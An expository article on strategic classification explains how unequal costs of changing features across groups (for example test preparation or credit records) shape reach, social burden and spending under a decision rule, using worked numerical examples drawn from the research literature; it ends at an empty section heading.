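# Unequal costs of changing features across groups in strategic classification

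## How people respond to a decision rule, and two ways groups can differ

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules that people can see and respond to. A university, bank or employer accepts or rejects applicants based on measured features such as a test score, credit record or CV. Applicants who know which features count then change them, at some cost to themselves, to get accepted. The field combines machine learning, which produces the rules, with game theory, which describes how people react to them. Early work mostly assumed that the same change costs everyone the same. When costs differ between groups, a single cutoff can give two groups very different chances of acceptance, because members of one can raise their scores at lower cost.

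University admission by test score is the standard example. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan note in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) that admission in Australia, Brazil and China often depends on a single exam result. American colleges that use the SAT also consider other factors. Applicants can pay to raise their scores. According to *Exam ready* (2025), a Brookings review of the American evidence, self-guided commercial programmes cost $159 to $397, and one large company charges $175 to $364 an hour for private tutoring. The gains are modest. One study, co-written by the SAT's publisher, found that students who spent at least six hours on a free online course scored 21 points higher, on a test with a maximum of 1600, than students who did not use it. Still, Brookings judges that preparation can raise scores enough to matter for admission.

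### The order of play

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this situation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury is the decision-maker, here the university, and Contestant is an applicant. Jury moves first by publishing a rule, such as "admit everyone who scores at least 0.75" on a scale from 0 to 1. Each applicant knows the rule and her own starting score, and decides whether a higher score is worth the cost. The university then sees only the score she presents and applies the rule it announced. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other responds knowing that commitment. The university can foresee how applicants in general will respond, but it never learns any particular applicant's starting score.

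The applicant weighs two quantities. One is the value of a place, which most papers scale to 1. The other is the update cost, meaning everything she gives up to move from one score to another: money, time, lost opportunities, trouble. Because the place is worth 1, the cost comes out as a fraction of what the place is worth to her. If she starts at x and presents x′, her payoff is

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

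where f(x′) is 1 if the rule accepts x′ and 0 if it does not, and c(x, x′) is the update cost. Her best response is the x′ that makes this payoff largest. (Hardt and colleagues label acceptance +1 and rejection −1, so that a place is worth 2 in their formulas. Only the units differ.)

Suppose that a place is worth 1 to each applicant, the cutoff is 0.75, and raising a score costs 4 per unit. An applicant who starts at 0.8 does nothing, since she is already above the cutoff. One who starts at 0.6 raises her score by 0.15, which costs 0.6 and leaves her 0.4 ahead. She stops at the cutoff because a higher score brings her nothing more. An applicant who starts at 0.4 would have to spend 1.4 to reach the cutoff, which is more than the place is worth, and a smaller rise would not get her in, so she stays where she is. An applicant for whom reaching the cutoff costs exactly 1 is indifferent. Hardt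 and colleagues assume that she stays put, while *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) counts her among the accepted. The second convention makes the arithmetic simpler, and the choice makes no substantive difference when scores are spread out continuously.

A person's reach is the largest change in score that is worth its cost. With a constant cost per unit, reach equals the value of acceptance divided by that cost, here 1/4 = 0.25. The effective cutoff is the lowest starting score from which someone can still get in. It equals the published cutoff minus the reach, so for applicants with this reach, the university's cutoff of 0.75 gives an effective cutoff of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

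Real rules usually combine several features, and the same idea applies to them. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) considers rules that add up features with fixed weights, when each feature has its own cost per unit. A person's best response is to put all her effort into the feature that adds most to the total per unit of cost. If a test point counts twice as much as a coursework point but costs three times as much, she does better to work on coursework. Her reach, now measured in the combined score, is the value of acceptance multiplied by the highest ratio of weight to cost.

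Milli and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone plays the exact best response, partly because people learn how a rule works gradually. They give the example of self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. User studies in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) support a different concern, that people misjudge how much weight a rule puts on each feature and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. People may also not respond at all. When the company behind the ACT, the SAT's main rival, gave a random group of students free access to its online test-preparation course, more than half never opened it, according to Brookings. Those students may have decided that the time and trouble outweighed the expected gain, which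 would fit the model and mean that price was never the main cost, or they may have made no such calculation. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations. Reach is therefore safer as a measure of what a person could do than as a forecast of what she will do.

### Gaming, improvement and the two kinds of mistake

Hardt and colleagues give the example of an admissions office that might like to use the number of books in the parents' home, because it correlates strongly with success at school. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with unread books. This is gaming, a response that changes the features but not the quality the rule is meant to detect. Improvement changes both. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish the two by whether the person's response causes a positive change in the outcome itself or only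 in its prediction.

The same purchase can be partly gaming and partly improvement. A preparation course teaches tricks of timing and format, but also some algebra. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this, but their model assumes that preparation adds nothing to a student's readiness for college. Most of the field makes the same choice. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes existing work as concerned mainly with people who alter their observable features to cross a threshold. If effort is pure gaming, an applicant's starting score determines whether she deserves a place, and the university would like to discount whatever she does afterwards. But an applicant who crosses the threshold through real improvement deserves her place.

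Under the gaming assumption, a false positive is an applicant who gets in although her starting score shows that she is unqualified, and a false negative is an applicant who stays out although her starting score shows that she is qualified. Suppose that only applicants who start at 0.5 or above are truly qualified, and that the university naively publishes 0.5 as its cutoff. With a reach of 0.25, everyone who starts at 0.25 or above gets in, and those who start between 0.25 and 0.5 are false positives.

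### When everyone pays the same

The university can correct for this by publishing a higher cutoff. If it announces 0.75, an applicant who starts at 0.5 can reach the cutoff at a cost of exactly 1, the value of a place. An applicant who starts at 0.49 would face a cost of 1.04, and so stays out. The university therefore admits the same people it would have admitted if nobody could alter a score. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that this holds for weighted-sum rules in general: raising the threshold by the reach restores the original decision for every person.

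Hardt and colleagues had reached a broader version in the founding paper, published in 2016. Their result covers what they call separable costs, where the cost of a move depends on the difference between a value assigned to the end point and one assigned to the starting point. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50 books. For such costs, they gave an efficient procedure that learns from labelled examples and comes as close as one likes to the best accuracy any rule could achieve against people who respond. For costs in general, however, even those that behave like ordinary distances, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a very widely held belief in computer science is false. In an experiment on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method allowed for errors in the estimate of the spammers'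 costs and beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

The higher cutoff undoes the effect of gaming on who gets in, but applicants still spend on preparation, including some who previously had no need to. An applicant who starts at 0.6 would have been admitted without preparation under a cutoff of 0.5, but she has to buy preparation to get in under a cutoff of 0.75.

The result also assumes that everyone has the same cost function and that the decision-maker knows it. The experiment with misjudged costs relaxes this only slightly, because the decision-maker is somewhat wrong about a cost that everyone still shares. A correction of 0.25 suits only people whose reach is 0.25. Hu and colleagues show that when groups face different costs and the university has to use the same rule for both, some errors generally remain however well it knows those costs, and these errors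 consistently favor one group.

### Different starting points and different costs

Groups facing a decision rule can differ in two main ways. Their features may come from different distributions, or they may differ in their ability to adapt. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, a survey of the field, sorts the research on unequal groups by these two differences and includes unequal knowledge of the rule, as well as unequal costs, in the second. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, use the term feature bias when one group starts lower, in the sense that for any score within the range, a larger share of that group falls below it. They use cost-function bias when the same update has a higher cost for one group.

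Suppose the groups differ only in feature bias. Both have a cost of 4 per unit and face a cutoff of 0.75, so both have a reach of 0.25 and an effective cutoff of 0.5. Starting scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in the first group and from 0 to 0.8 in the second, so 62.5 per cent of the first group and 37.5 per cent of the second get in. Despite this large gap, any two applicants with the same starting score get the same decision, whichever group they belong to.

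With cost-function bias alone, starting scores have the same spread in both groups, but raising a score costs one group 4 per unit and the other 8. Suppose two applicants, one from each group, have records that were indistinguishable before the rule appeared. Both start at 0.6 and need another 0.15. The increase costs the first applicant 0.6, so that applicant makes it and gets in. It would cost the second 1.2, which is more than the place is worth, so that applicant stays out.

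In a model, we can therefore separate the two differences by comparing people who start at the same level. This is harder in data, where starting scores are often recorded but costs rarely are. In a large sample of American credit scores, Milli and colleagues could observe feature bias directly, because Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. They thought it plausible that raising a score also costs Black borrowers more, since closing a debt is easier on a higher wage, but they had to assume numbers for the costs.

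Differences in starting points and differences in costs are easy to confuse in the case of test preparation. Better-off American students use it more. In a 2012 survey that Brookings analysed, 69 per cent of pupils in the top fifth by socioeconomic status had taken a preparation course, an admissions test or both by the spring of their third year of high school, against less than half in each of the bottom three fifths. Brookings thinks that preparation explains only a small share of the gap in SAT scores between classes, which also shows up in school grades and in the courses that pupils take. Black and white pupils in the same survey had prepared or sat a test at nearly equal rates, 56 and 55 per cent, while in 2023 the average SAT score was 908 for Black students and 1082 for white students. Costs may still have been unequal, since one group may have given up more to reach the same rate.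 But most of the difference in SAT scores looks like a difference in starting points, and the effect of unequal costs has to be worked out separately.

### An example with numbers

An artificial case in which the groups differ only in cost shows that part on its own. Hu and colleagues analyse such a case, with evenly spread scores and one group's costs a fixed fraction of the other's. The figures below are an invented example of this set-up, chosen for easy arithmetic.

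| | Lower-cost group | Higher-cost group |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scores | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Uniform from 0 to 1 |
| Truly qualified | From 0.5 upwards | From 0.5 upwards |
| Value of acceptance | 1 | 1 |
| Update cost per unit of score | 4 | 8 |
| Reach | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/8 = 0.125 |

"Uniform" means that each interval of the scale holds a share of the group proportional to its length, so a tenth of each group starts between 0.3 and 0.4, and half of each group is qualified. Raising a score from 0.3 to 0.4 costs a member of the lower-cost group 0.4 and a member of the higher-cost group 0.8. Papers often call these groups advantaged and disadvantaged, or A and B. Hu and colleagues also allow the level at which applicants count as truly qualified to differ between groups, for instance because the same SAT score may signal more ability in a student from a worse school. The example uses the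 same level for both groups and assumes no feature bias, so a gap between them under a common cutoff can only come from the difference in their costs per unit of score, 4 and 8.

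## How cost differences are written into the model

Two numbers fully describe the difference between the groups in the example above, because there is only one score and each additional point costs the same as the last. When points get harder to gain or the rule uses several features, researchers have to specify more about how the groups' costs compare. They have done this in several ways, and the choice affects how large a gap in reach a given gap in cost produces.

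### Costs along a single score

Hu and colleagues assume fairly little. They give each group its own cost function, c_A for the lower-cost group and c_B for the higher-cost group, and the cost of moving from x to y is the difference between the function's values at those two points. They then require that, for every x and every y at least as high,

c_A(y) − c_A(x) ≤ c_B(y) − c_B(x).

Every upward move therefore costs group B at least as much as it costs group A. The condition does not specify the size of the difference, which may be zero for some moves. With a single score, B's cost curve is at least as steep as A's at each point on the scale.

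With a linear cost of c per unit, reach is 1/c from every starting score, as in the running example. If the cost curves, the highest score a person can present is the y at which c(y) = c(x) + 1, so her reach depends on her starting score x. Hu and colleagues give an example with c_A(x) = 8√x + x and c_B(x) = 12√x, where raising a score by a given amount costs less the higher the score already is. From a start of 0.3, a member of group A can gain 0.13 and a member of group B 0.10. From 0.6, they can gain 0.17 and 0.14. A small increase costs group B 50% more than group A at the bottom of the scale but only 20% more at the top.

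Milli and colleagues use a stricter form, in which group b's cost for any move is κ times group a's. That is, c_b(x, x′) = κ c_a(x, x′), where κ is above 1 and the same for every move. In the example with costs of 4 and 8, κ = 2. Because a single number describes the disadvantage, a researcher who lacks data on costs can try several values of κ, as Milli and colleagues did with credit scores.

They also assume that the cost of a move depends only on how likely people with the old and new features are to be qualified, and that moving to an equal or lower likelihood is free. This reduces any number of features to one scale, so it no longer matters which feature a person changes. Hu and colleagues object that a student cannot freely exchange a worse record of extracurricular activities for a higher SAT score, so their own model keeps the features separate.

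Keswani and Celis set an upper and a lower limit on the gradient of each group's cost function, which here means how much an extra point costs, and otherwise leave the function's shape open. Suppose an extra point always costs between 3 and 5 in one group and between 6 and 10 in the other. Reach is then between 0.20 and 0.33 in the first group and between 0.10 and 0.17 in the second. Members of the same group can have different cost functions as long as they all stay within the limits, so the decision-maker does not have to model each person. Looser limits allow less to be concluded about how the groups compare. If the ranges were 3 to 7 and 6 to 10, some members of the second group might reach further than some members of the first. When Keswani and Celis tried a squared cost on credit scores, their limits were 2 and 100, and fewer rules met their constraint on unequal costs than under a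 linear cost.

Some models omit the cost function and directly limit how far people can change their features. In the experiments of *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024), each group has a manipulation budget. One profile gives four groups budgets of 0.5, 2, 0 and 1, so members of the third group cannot respond at all. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) lists a related device, the manipulation graph, among the standard cost structures. The graph specifies which features a person can move to from their current ones. Budgets and graphs are convenient when only the range of possible responses matters, but they do not show what a response costs the people who make it.

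### When each further step costs more

Often the first few points are easy to gain and later ones are hard. A quadratic cost captures this. Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, studies programmes whose applicants can change the records that determine eligibility, such as a subsidised scheme for building credit. A move of distance d costs λd²/2, and each group has its own λ. Setting this cost equal to 1, the value of getting in, gives

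d = √(2/λ).

Reach is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the cost parameter. With λ = 32, it is 0.25, the same as the lower-cost group's reach in the running example. Doubling λ to 64 reduces it to 0.18, whereas doubling a straight-line cost reduces it to 0.125. A group whose cost for any given move is exactly twice the other group's therefore has 71 per cent of the other's reach under the quadratic cost and 50 per cent under the straight-line cost. In one of Bong's examples, the groups have reaches of 0.90 and 0.35, which requires the higher-cost group's λ to be 6.6 times the other's. If we know only that one group's costs are double another's, and not the shape of the cost, we can infer little about their relative power to respond.

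The quadratic form also makes the total cost of a change depend on how many steps it takes. Two steps of 0.1 cost half as much in total as one step of 0.2, whereas under the cost functions of Hu and colleagues, going from 0.5 to 0.7 costs the same in one step as in two. If people can improve their records a little each year, a one-round quadratic model overstates what the change costs them.

### Rules that use several features

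With several features, the simplest choice is to give each one a constant cost per unit of change. This cost is c_A,i for feature i in group A and c_B,i in group B, and the ordering condition requires c_A,i ≤ c_B,i for every feature.

A person still does best by working on the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, which Hu and colleagues call a "bang for your buck" principle. That ratio is how far she can raise her weighted total. If two features tie, she can work on any mix of them, and if she reaches the top of the scale on one, she moves to the next best.

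Two groups with different costs can respond to the same rule by changing different features. In the following invented example, a test counts twice as much as coursework.

| | Lower-cost group | Higher-cost group |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit of test score (weight 2) | 4 | 12 |
| Cost per unit of coursework (weight 1) | 3 | 4 |
| Weight divided by cost, test | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Weight divided by cost, coursework | 0.33 | 0.25 |
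| Feature worth changing | Test | Coursework |
| Reach in the weighted total | 0.50 | 0.25 |

For example, two applicants, one from each group, might both fall 0.2 short of the cutoff. The one from the lower-cost group gets in by raising her test score by 0.1, at a cost of 0.4. The same increase would cost the other applicant 1.2, which is more than the place is worth, but she can still get in by raising her coursework by 0.2, at a cost of 0.8.

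The ratio of the groups' reaches depends on the rule as well as on their costs. Under the rule in the table, the lower-cost group has twice the reach of the other. If the university used only the test, the reaches would be 0.25 and 0.083, a ratio of three to one. If it used only coursework, they would be 0.33 and 0.25, a ratio of four to three. Milli and colleagues' assumption that one group's costs are a constant multiple of the other's cannot capture this effect, because both groups then choose the same feature and the ratio of their reaches is the same under every rule.

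The linear form is common in applied work. For an experiment on census data with a rule that predicts high income, Keswani and Celis assumed a cost of 100 for changing one's class of worker, 10 for occupation and 1 for weekly hours, with an infinite cost for features such as age. They doubled every finite cost for Black people. *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation* (2020) gives an example in which two groups have the same costs for changing features that reflect real improvement, but one group has higher costs for changing features that only allow gaming.

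A linear cost leads people to put everything into one feature, which can look unrealistic. Quadratic costs spread the effort. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, give each group a cost matrix A. Its diagonal entries hold the cost of changing each feature, and the other entries record whether changing two features together costs more or less than changing them separately. If Δ is the list of changes, the cost is ½ΔᵀAΔ. Their rule has no cutoff. People benefit from every extra bit of a linear score with weights w, as borrowers might if each point lowered their interest rate, and so they maximise

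wᵀΔ − ½ΔᵀAΔ.

At the best response, a small increase in any feature adds as much to the cost as to the score. This gives w = AΔ, where w is the vector of score weights, A is the cost matrix, and Δ is the change in features. Therefore Δ = A⁻¹w.

To make group 1 the lower-cost group, Avasarala and colleagues assume that A₂ − A₁ is positive definite, so any change to one or more features costs group 2 strictly more. In their numerical example, the weights are 1 and 0.5, and the costs on the diagonal are 2 and 1 for group 1 and 4 and 3 for group 2. Members of group 1 raise both features by 0.5 and gain 0.75 in score, while members of group 2 raise the first feature by 0.25 and the second by 0.17 and gain 0.33. Group 2 favours the first feature because its relative disadvantage is smaller there. The assumption guarantees that group 1 gains more in total, but not that it changes every feature more,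 because group 2 may have an especially low cost for changing two features together.

The formula for Δ does not include starting features. Without a cutoff, nobody is too far away to try, so everyone in a group makes the same change, and fully informed groups move differently only because their costs differ. With a cutoff and quadratic costs, Keswani and Celis show that a person who moves goes in the same direction, A⁻¹w, but only as far as she needs to reach the cutoff. She moves only if doing so is worth the cost, which depends on where she started.

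The combination of cost and rule determines what happens when all of a group's costs double:

| Cost | Rule | Response | Effect of doubling all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant price c per unit | Cutoff | Reach of 1/c | Reach falls by 50% |
| Quadratic, λd²/2 | Cutoff | Reach of √(2/λ) | Reach falls by 29% |
| Quadratic, ½ΔᵀAΔ | Linear score | Movement of A⁻¹w | Movement falls by 50% |

In all of these forms, a person changes each feature directly. Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025), in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, allow a change in one feature to affect others. For example, a video maker who switches topic may also change how explicit the video is. They collect these spillovers in a matrix C, and for people who know the whole rule, effort becomes A⁻¹Cᵀw. The effective weight on a feature then includes what it adds to the score through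 other features. If each unit of coursework in the test and coursework example also raised the test score by half a unit, a unit of coursework would add 2 to the total instead of 1, and both groups would choose coursework.

### What the cost stands for

Money is only part of an update cost. Milli and colleagues give three examples of groups that face higher costs, each for a different reason.

Many universities let academics stop the tenure clock, the period in which they have to earn a permanent post, for a year after the birth of a child. Both men and women can use the policy, but Milli and colleagues cite research that found the gap between their tenure rates grew after universities adopted it. The suggested explanation is that women still do more of the work of bearing and raising children, so men get more research done while the clock is stopped. On this account, an hour of research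 costs women more because they have to give up more for it.

Their second example concerns high-achieving students from poor families, many of whom never apply to selective colleges, even though financial aid would typically make those colleges cheaper for them. These students seem to have less access to information about college, and Milli and colleagues find it natural to assume that changing their admission features also costs them more. The third example is a social media company that identifies influencers by their number of followers. Wealthy users can buy followers, while others have to gain them one at a time.

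Hu and colleagues offer an argument for treating such different cases alike. An applicant is deciding whether to move from x to y. Let v be the value she puts on a decision, c the price of a change, and u a function that converts a price into the hardship it causes her. She makes the move if

v(rejected) ≤ v(accepted) − u(c(y) − c(x)).

Rearranging gives

c(y) − c(x) ≤ k, where k = u⁻¹(v(accepted) − v(rejected)).

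Here k is the highest price she is willing to pay. Dividing the price by k gives the update cost of the standard model, in which a place is worth 1, and she moves if this cost is at most 1. A group's update cost can therefore be higher because its members face higher prices, because the same price causes them more hardship, or because they gain less from being accepted.

For the lower-cost group in the running example, a place is worth 1, a unit of score has a price of 4, and each unit of money causes one unit of hardship, so the group's reach is 0.25. Doubling the price, doubling the hardship per unit of money, or halving the value of the place would each cut the reach to 0.125. In all three cases, the cost in the model is 8 per unit of score, and the university admits the same people.

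The argument also provides some support for the constant multiple. If two groups face the same prices and differ only in hardship or in the value of acceptance, only k differs between them. Dividing the same prices by two values of k gives costs that differ by the same factor for every move, as Milli and colleagues assume. Differences in the prices themselves need not follow this pattern, since one group may pay far more for tutoring and about the same for coursework. The example of bought followers fits the constant multiple poorly, because wealthy users can gain followers in a way that no one else can.

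Differences in risk aversion can also act like differences in cost. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (2022) models a principal who monitors the effort of two agents, and in this model a difference in risk aversion works through the same channel as a difference in the cost of effort. An applicant who worries about paying for a course and failing anyway may therefore behave like one who faces a higher price.

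Merging these sources is harmless when predicting who gets in under a given rule, but it makes it harder to judge whether the outcome is unfair or decide what to do about it. If members of one group make less effort because they want the place less, that may not be unjust. It is more serious if they want it just as much but cannot afford the course. Even wanting something less can result from injustice. Keswani and Celis note that past discrimination deters many African Americans from seeking new credit. The remedies also differ. Paying for test preparation lowers the price, but it would do little for students who do not know that a selective college would give them financial aid, and it would give no research time to a mother on a stopped tenure clock.

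The common unit also makes burdens hard to compare. A cost of 0.8 means a person gives up 80 per cent of what the place is worth to her. If a group has high costs only because its members value the place less, they may spend no more money or time and suffer no more hardship than anyone else, yet their burden in the model is heavier. Comparing burdens between groups in this unit assumes that acceptance is worth the same to both.

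Some group differences that affect effort are not differences in cost. In the selection contest of *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022), groups can differ both in the cost of effort and in how noisily the selector measures their quality. When costs are equal, candidates from the group with noisier measurements make more effort, and the other group is underrepresented. When costs differ and the prize is large enough, the noise no longer matters and the higher-cost group is underrepresented. A model that treated noise as a general disadvantage would therefore sometimes misidentify the underrepresented group.

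### Where a single group cost breaks down

The ordering condition, the constant multiple and the positive definite difference all rule out cases where each group has lower costs on some features. Suppose test scores cost one group 4 per unit and the other 8, while coursework costs the first group 6 and the second 4. A rule based only on the test gives the first group twice the reach of the second, while a rule based only on coursework gives the second group one and a half times the reach of the first. Which group has lower costs therefore depends on the weights the university chooses. Hu and colleagues defend their ordering as a description of societies in which one group is systematically disadvantaged at a task. This is reasonable for paid tutoring, but less obviously right for features that depend on time, location or contacts.

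Efthymiou and colleagues impose no ordering on their two cost matrices, so their model can handle cases where neither group has higher costs for every change. In simulations in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2021), giving the groups different cost matrices changed which features people could easily modify and which gave them the best return. In some cases, one group's outcomes worsened even though the decision-maker was trying to maximise the two groups' combined welfare.

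A group may also lack an option altogether. In Bong's credit example, an applicant can improve her record by becoming an authorised user on someone else's well-established credit card. The fee may be small, but she needs to know someone willing to share an account. Bong's general model therefore gives each group a set of feasible changes as well as a cost function. If no feasible change leads to acceptance, the cost of being accepted is infinite, which no finite κ can represent.

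Costs vary within groups too. Suppose that half of the higher-cost group pays 4 per unit of score and half pays 12, so that the average is 8. Those who pay 4 have a reach of 0.25, like the lower-cost group, and the rest have a reach of 0.083. A model that gives everyone the average cost predicts that nobody in the group who starts at 0.55 can get past a cutoff of 0.75, but half of them can. The model also understates the group's average reach, which is 0.17 rather than 0.125. Bong finds a related problem in simulations where people place different private values on acceptance: some people succeed from further below the cutoff than others who fail, so no single effective cutoff fits the group. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) describes fairness in what individuals pay as an open problem. The problem would remain even if everyone had the same cost function, because a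 person just below the cutoff has to pay and a similar person just above it does not.

Cost and starting features may also be impossible to separate. In *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* (2019), effort depends on how far a person has to climb in the ranking of her own social group. Suppose that going from 70 to 80 on a test takes a member of one group from the 50th to the 60th percentile of that group, and a member of another from the 60th to the 90th. The second person has to climb three times as many percentiles for the same ten points. The reason for measuring effort this way is that a score is harder to reach when few people in similar circumstances have reached it. But this measure turns feature bias into cost-function bias by definition, so a result that uses it cannot be used to determine how much of a disparity is due to each.

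Nearly all of these models hold costs fixed. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, point out that manipulation costs depend in practice on past decisions, and they build a two-stage model in which the current rule affects later costs. A decision-maker who estimates the groups' costs once and then changes the rule may therefore be relying on estimates that the new rule has made outdated.

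## What each group must pay, and what it actually pays

When changing features costs one group more, saying that its members have to make more effort can mean that they would have to pay more to be accepted, that they do pay more, or that they change their features more. High costs lead people to give up, so the group that would have to pay the most may actually pay the least and change its features the least.

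### Required cost, spending and distance

Milli and colleagues measure each person's required cost, which is the minimum cost of changing her features enough to be accepted. It is zero if she already meets the cutoff. A group's social burden is the average required cost among its qualified members, and the social burden gap is the higher-cost group's burden minus the lower-cost group's. A person's required cost counts in full even if it exceeds what being accepted is worth to her and she would never make the change.

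A person's spending is the cost of her best response. It is zero if she needs no change or if she gives up. Distance is how much her best response changes her score, regardless of what each point costs.

In the running example, the qualified members of both groups start evenly spread between 0.5 and 1, so their density on that range is 2. Suppose the university sets a cutoff of 0.7. A qualified applicant who starts at x, below the cutoff, is short by 0.7 − x, and making this up costs 4 per unit in one group and 8 in the other. The social burdens are

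lower-cost group: ∫ 4(0.7 − x) · 2 dx = 0.16, for x from 0.5 to 0.7;

higher-cost group: ∫ 8(0.7 − x) · 2 dx = 0.32, for x from 0.5 to 0.7.

The lower-cost group has a reach of 0.25 and therefore an effective cutoff of 0.45. All of its qualified members find a place worth the cost, so their average spending equals their burden, 0.16. The higher-cost group has an effective cutoff of 0.575. The 15 per cent of its qualified members who start below that level give up and spend nothing, which leaves an average over all its qualified members of

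∫ 8(0.7 − x) · 2 dx = 0.125, for x from 0.575 to 0.7.

Leaving the 4 and the 8 out of the spending integrals gives the average distance moved, which is 0.04 in the lower-cost group and 0.016 in the higher-cost group. The higher-cost group faces twice the required cost, but it spends about a fifth less and moves less than half as far. So even if a survey found that richer families spend more on tutoring, tutoring could still cost poorer families more.

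The comparison changes with the cutoff. Each cell below gives the lower-cost group's average first, then the higher-cost group's.

| Cutoff | Required cost | Spending | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.010 / 0.010 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 / 0.32 | 0.16 / 0.125 | 0.040 / 0.016 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 / 0.72 | 0.25 / 0.125 | 0.063 / 0.016 |

When the cutoff is 0.6, every qualified applicant in both groups can reach it and does, but the higher-cost group pays twice as much. Above 0.625, some qualified members of the higher-cost group give up. Each further rise makes some people just below the new cutoff pay for the first time, while an equal number furthest below it stop trying, so the group's average spending stays at 0.125. The lower-cost group's average spending overtakes that at a cutoff of about 0.68 and keeps rising until the cutoff reaches 0.75.

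Averages over everyone also don't show how much the people who pay are paying. At a cutoff of 0.7, 40 per cent of the qualified people in the lower-cost group pay, and they pay an average of 0.4. In the higher-cost group, only 25 per cent of the qualified people pay, but they pay an average of 0.5.

### What the social burden counts

Of the higher-cost group's burden of 0.32, only 0.125 is money, time or effort that people actually spend. The other 0.195 is the required cost for people who do not try. For example, an applicant from this group who starts at 0.5 enters the average with a required cost of 1.6, although by not trying she loses only a place worth 1. The social burden can therefore overstate harm, while spending understates it because it leaves out the value of the places lost by people who do not try.

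Milli and colleagues consider the average payoff of qualified people after they respond, a measure that avoids both problems. With a cutoff of 0.7, all qualified people in the lower-cost group get in and spend 0.16 on average, for a payoff of 0.84. In the higher-cost group, 85 per cent of qualified people get in and average spending is 0.125, for a payoff of 0.725. The higher-cost group's payoff is 0.115 lower, a smaller gap than the social burden gap of 0.16 but in the same direction.

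They still prefer the social burden, because the payoff means little unless people play their best responses, and they doubt that people do. The required cost depends only on the rule, the starting features and the cost function. This is a good reason to use it to measure the obstacle a rule puts in front of a group, but a weaker reason to use it to measure what the group suffers, which depends on how people respond.

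The choice also affects what can be proved. The payoff gap is never negative, but it need not grow as the cutoff rises. In the running example, it levels off at 0.125 once the cutoff reaches 0.75. If no qualified applicant started above 0.7, a cutoff of 0.95 would leave both groups with a payoff of zero, and so no gap, while the required costs would keep rising and diverging.

Milli and colleagues give two reasons for concern about a large burden gap. Of two equally qualified people, the one who faces the higher cost may decide not to take part. If she takes part and is accepted, the expense may still hold her back afterwards, for example through student loans. The first reason concerns the cost she would have to pay and the second concerns what she actually spends, so a full account of the disadvantage should include both figures.

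They average over only the qualified, because accepting an unqualified person can harm that person, as when a bank lends to someone who will default. Their results also hold for averages over everyone, but the numbers can be very different. With a cutoff of 0.7, the required cost averaged over all applicants is 0.98 in the lower-cost group and 1.96 in the other, mostly because of people who start too far from the cutoff to try.

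### Why the gap grows when only costs differ

Suppose that the qualified members of groups a and b have the same distribution of features, and that every change costs group b κ times what it costs group a, with κ above 1. Milli and colleagues prove that the social burden gap is then never negative and never shrinks as the cutoff rises.

The proof is short. For a qualified person with features x, the required cost is the smallest value of c(x, x′) over all the x′ that the rule accepts. Multiplying every cost by κ leaves the cheapest acceptable change the same and multiplies its cost by κ. A member of group b with features x therefore has κ times the required cost of a member of group a with the same features. Since the two groups have the same distribution of x, averaging gives B_b = κB_a, where B_a and B_b are the burdens at a cutoff τ, and hence

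gap(τ) = B_b(τ) − B_a(τ) = (κ − 1) B_a(τ).

Raising the cutoff τ only removes feature values that would be accepted, so nobody's required cost can fall. B_a therefore never falls as τ rises, and neither does the gap.

In the running example κ is 2, so the gap equals the lower-cost group's burden, which is 4(τ − 0.5)² for cutoffs τ from 0.5 to 1. The gap grows ninefold, from 0.04 at a cutoff of 0.6 to 0.36 at 0.8, although the ratio of the groups' costs stays the same. The argument applies to both linear and nonlinear costs, including the quadratic cost λd²/2 with a different λ for each group.

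When there is a single score, the result does not require one group's costs to be a constant multiple of the other's. Hu and colleagues' weaker ordering assumes that every upward move costs group b at least as much as group a. Let D(x) be group b's cost curve minus group a's at x. Under this ordering, D never falls as x rises. Moving from a score x below the cutoff τ up to the cutoff costs a member of group b D(τ) − D(x) more than a member of group a. This extra cost cannot shrink as τ rises, so the gap between the groups' burdens still grows or stays level, but it is no longer a fixed multiple of one group's burden.

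With several features and constant costs per unit, the ratio of the groups' burdens also depends on the weights in the rule. Keswani and Celis show that a person's required cost is her shortfall in the weighted total divided by the highest ratio of weight to unit cost among her features. If both groups have the same starting features, their burdens are therefore inversely proportional to their reaches. In the earlier example of a test and coursework, the higher-cost group's burden would be between 4/3 and 3 times the other group's, depending on the weights.

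That case also shows that distance is an ambiguous measure. To make up a shortfall of 0.2, the lower-cost applicant raises her test score by 0.1, while the higher-cost applicant raises her coursework by 0.2. The higher-cost applicant moves twice as far if a unit of coursework is treated as equal to a unit of test score, but both move the same distance if it is measured by the change in the weighted total.

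### The decision-maker's reason for a higher cutoff

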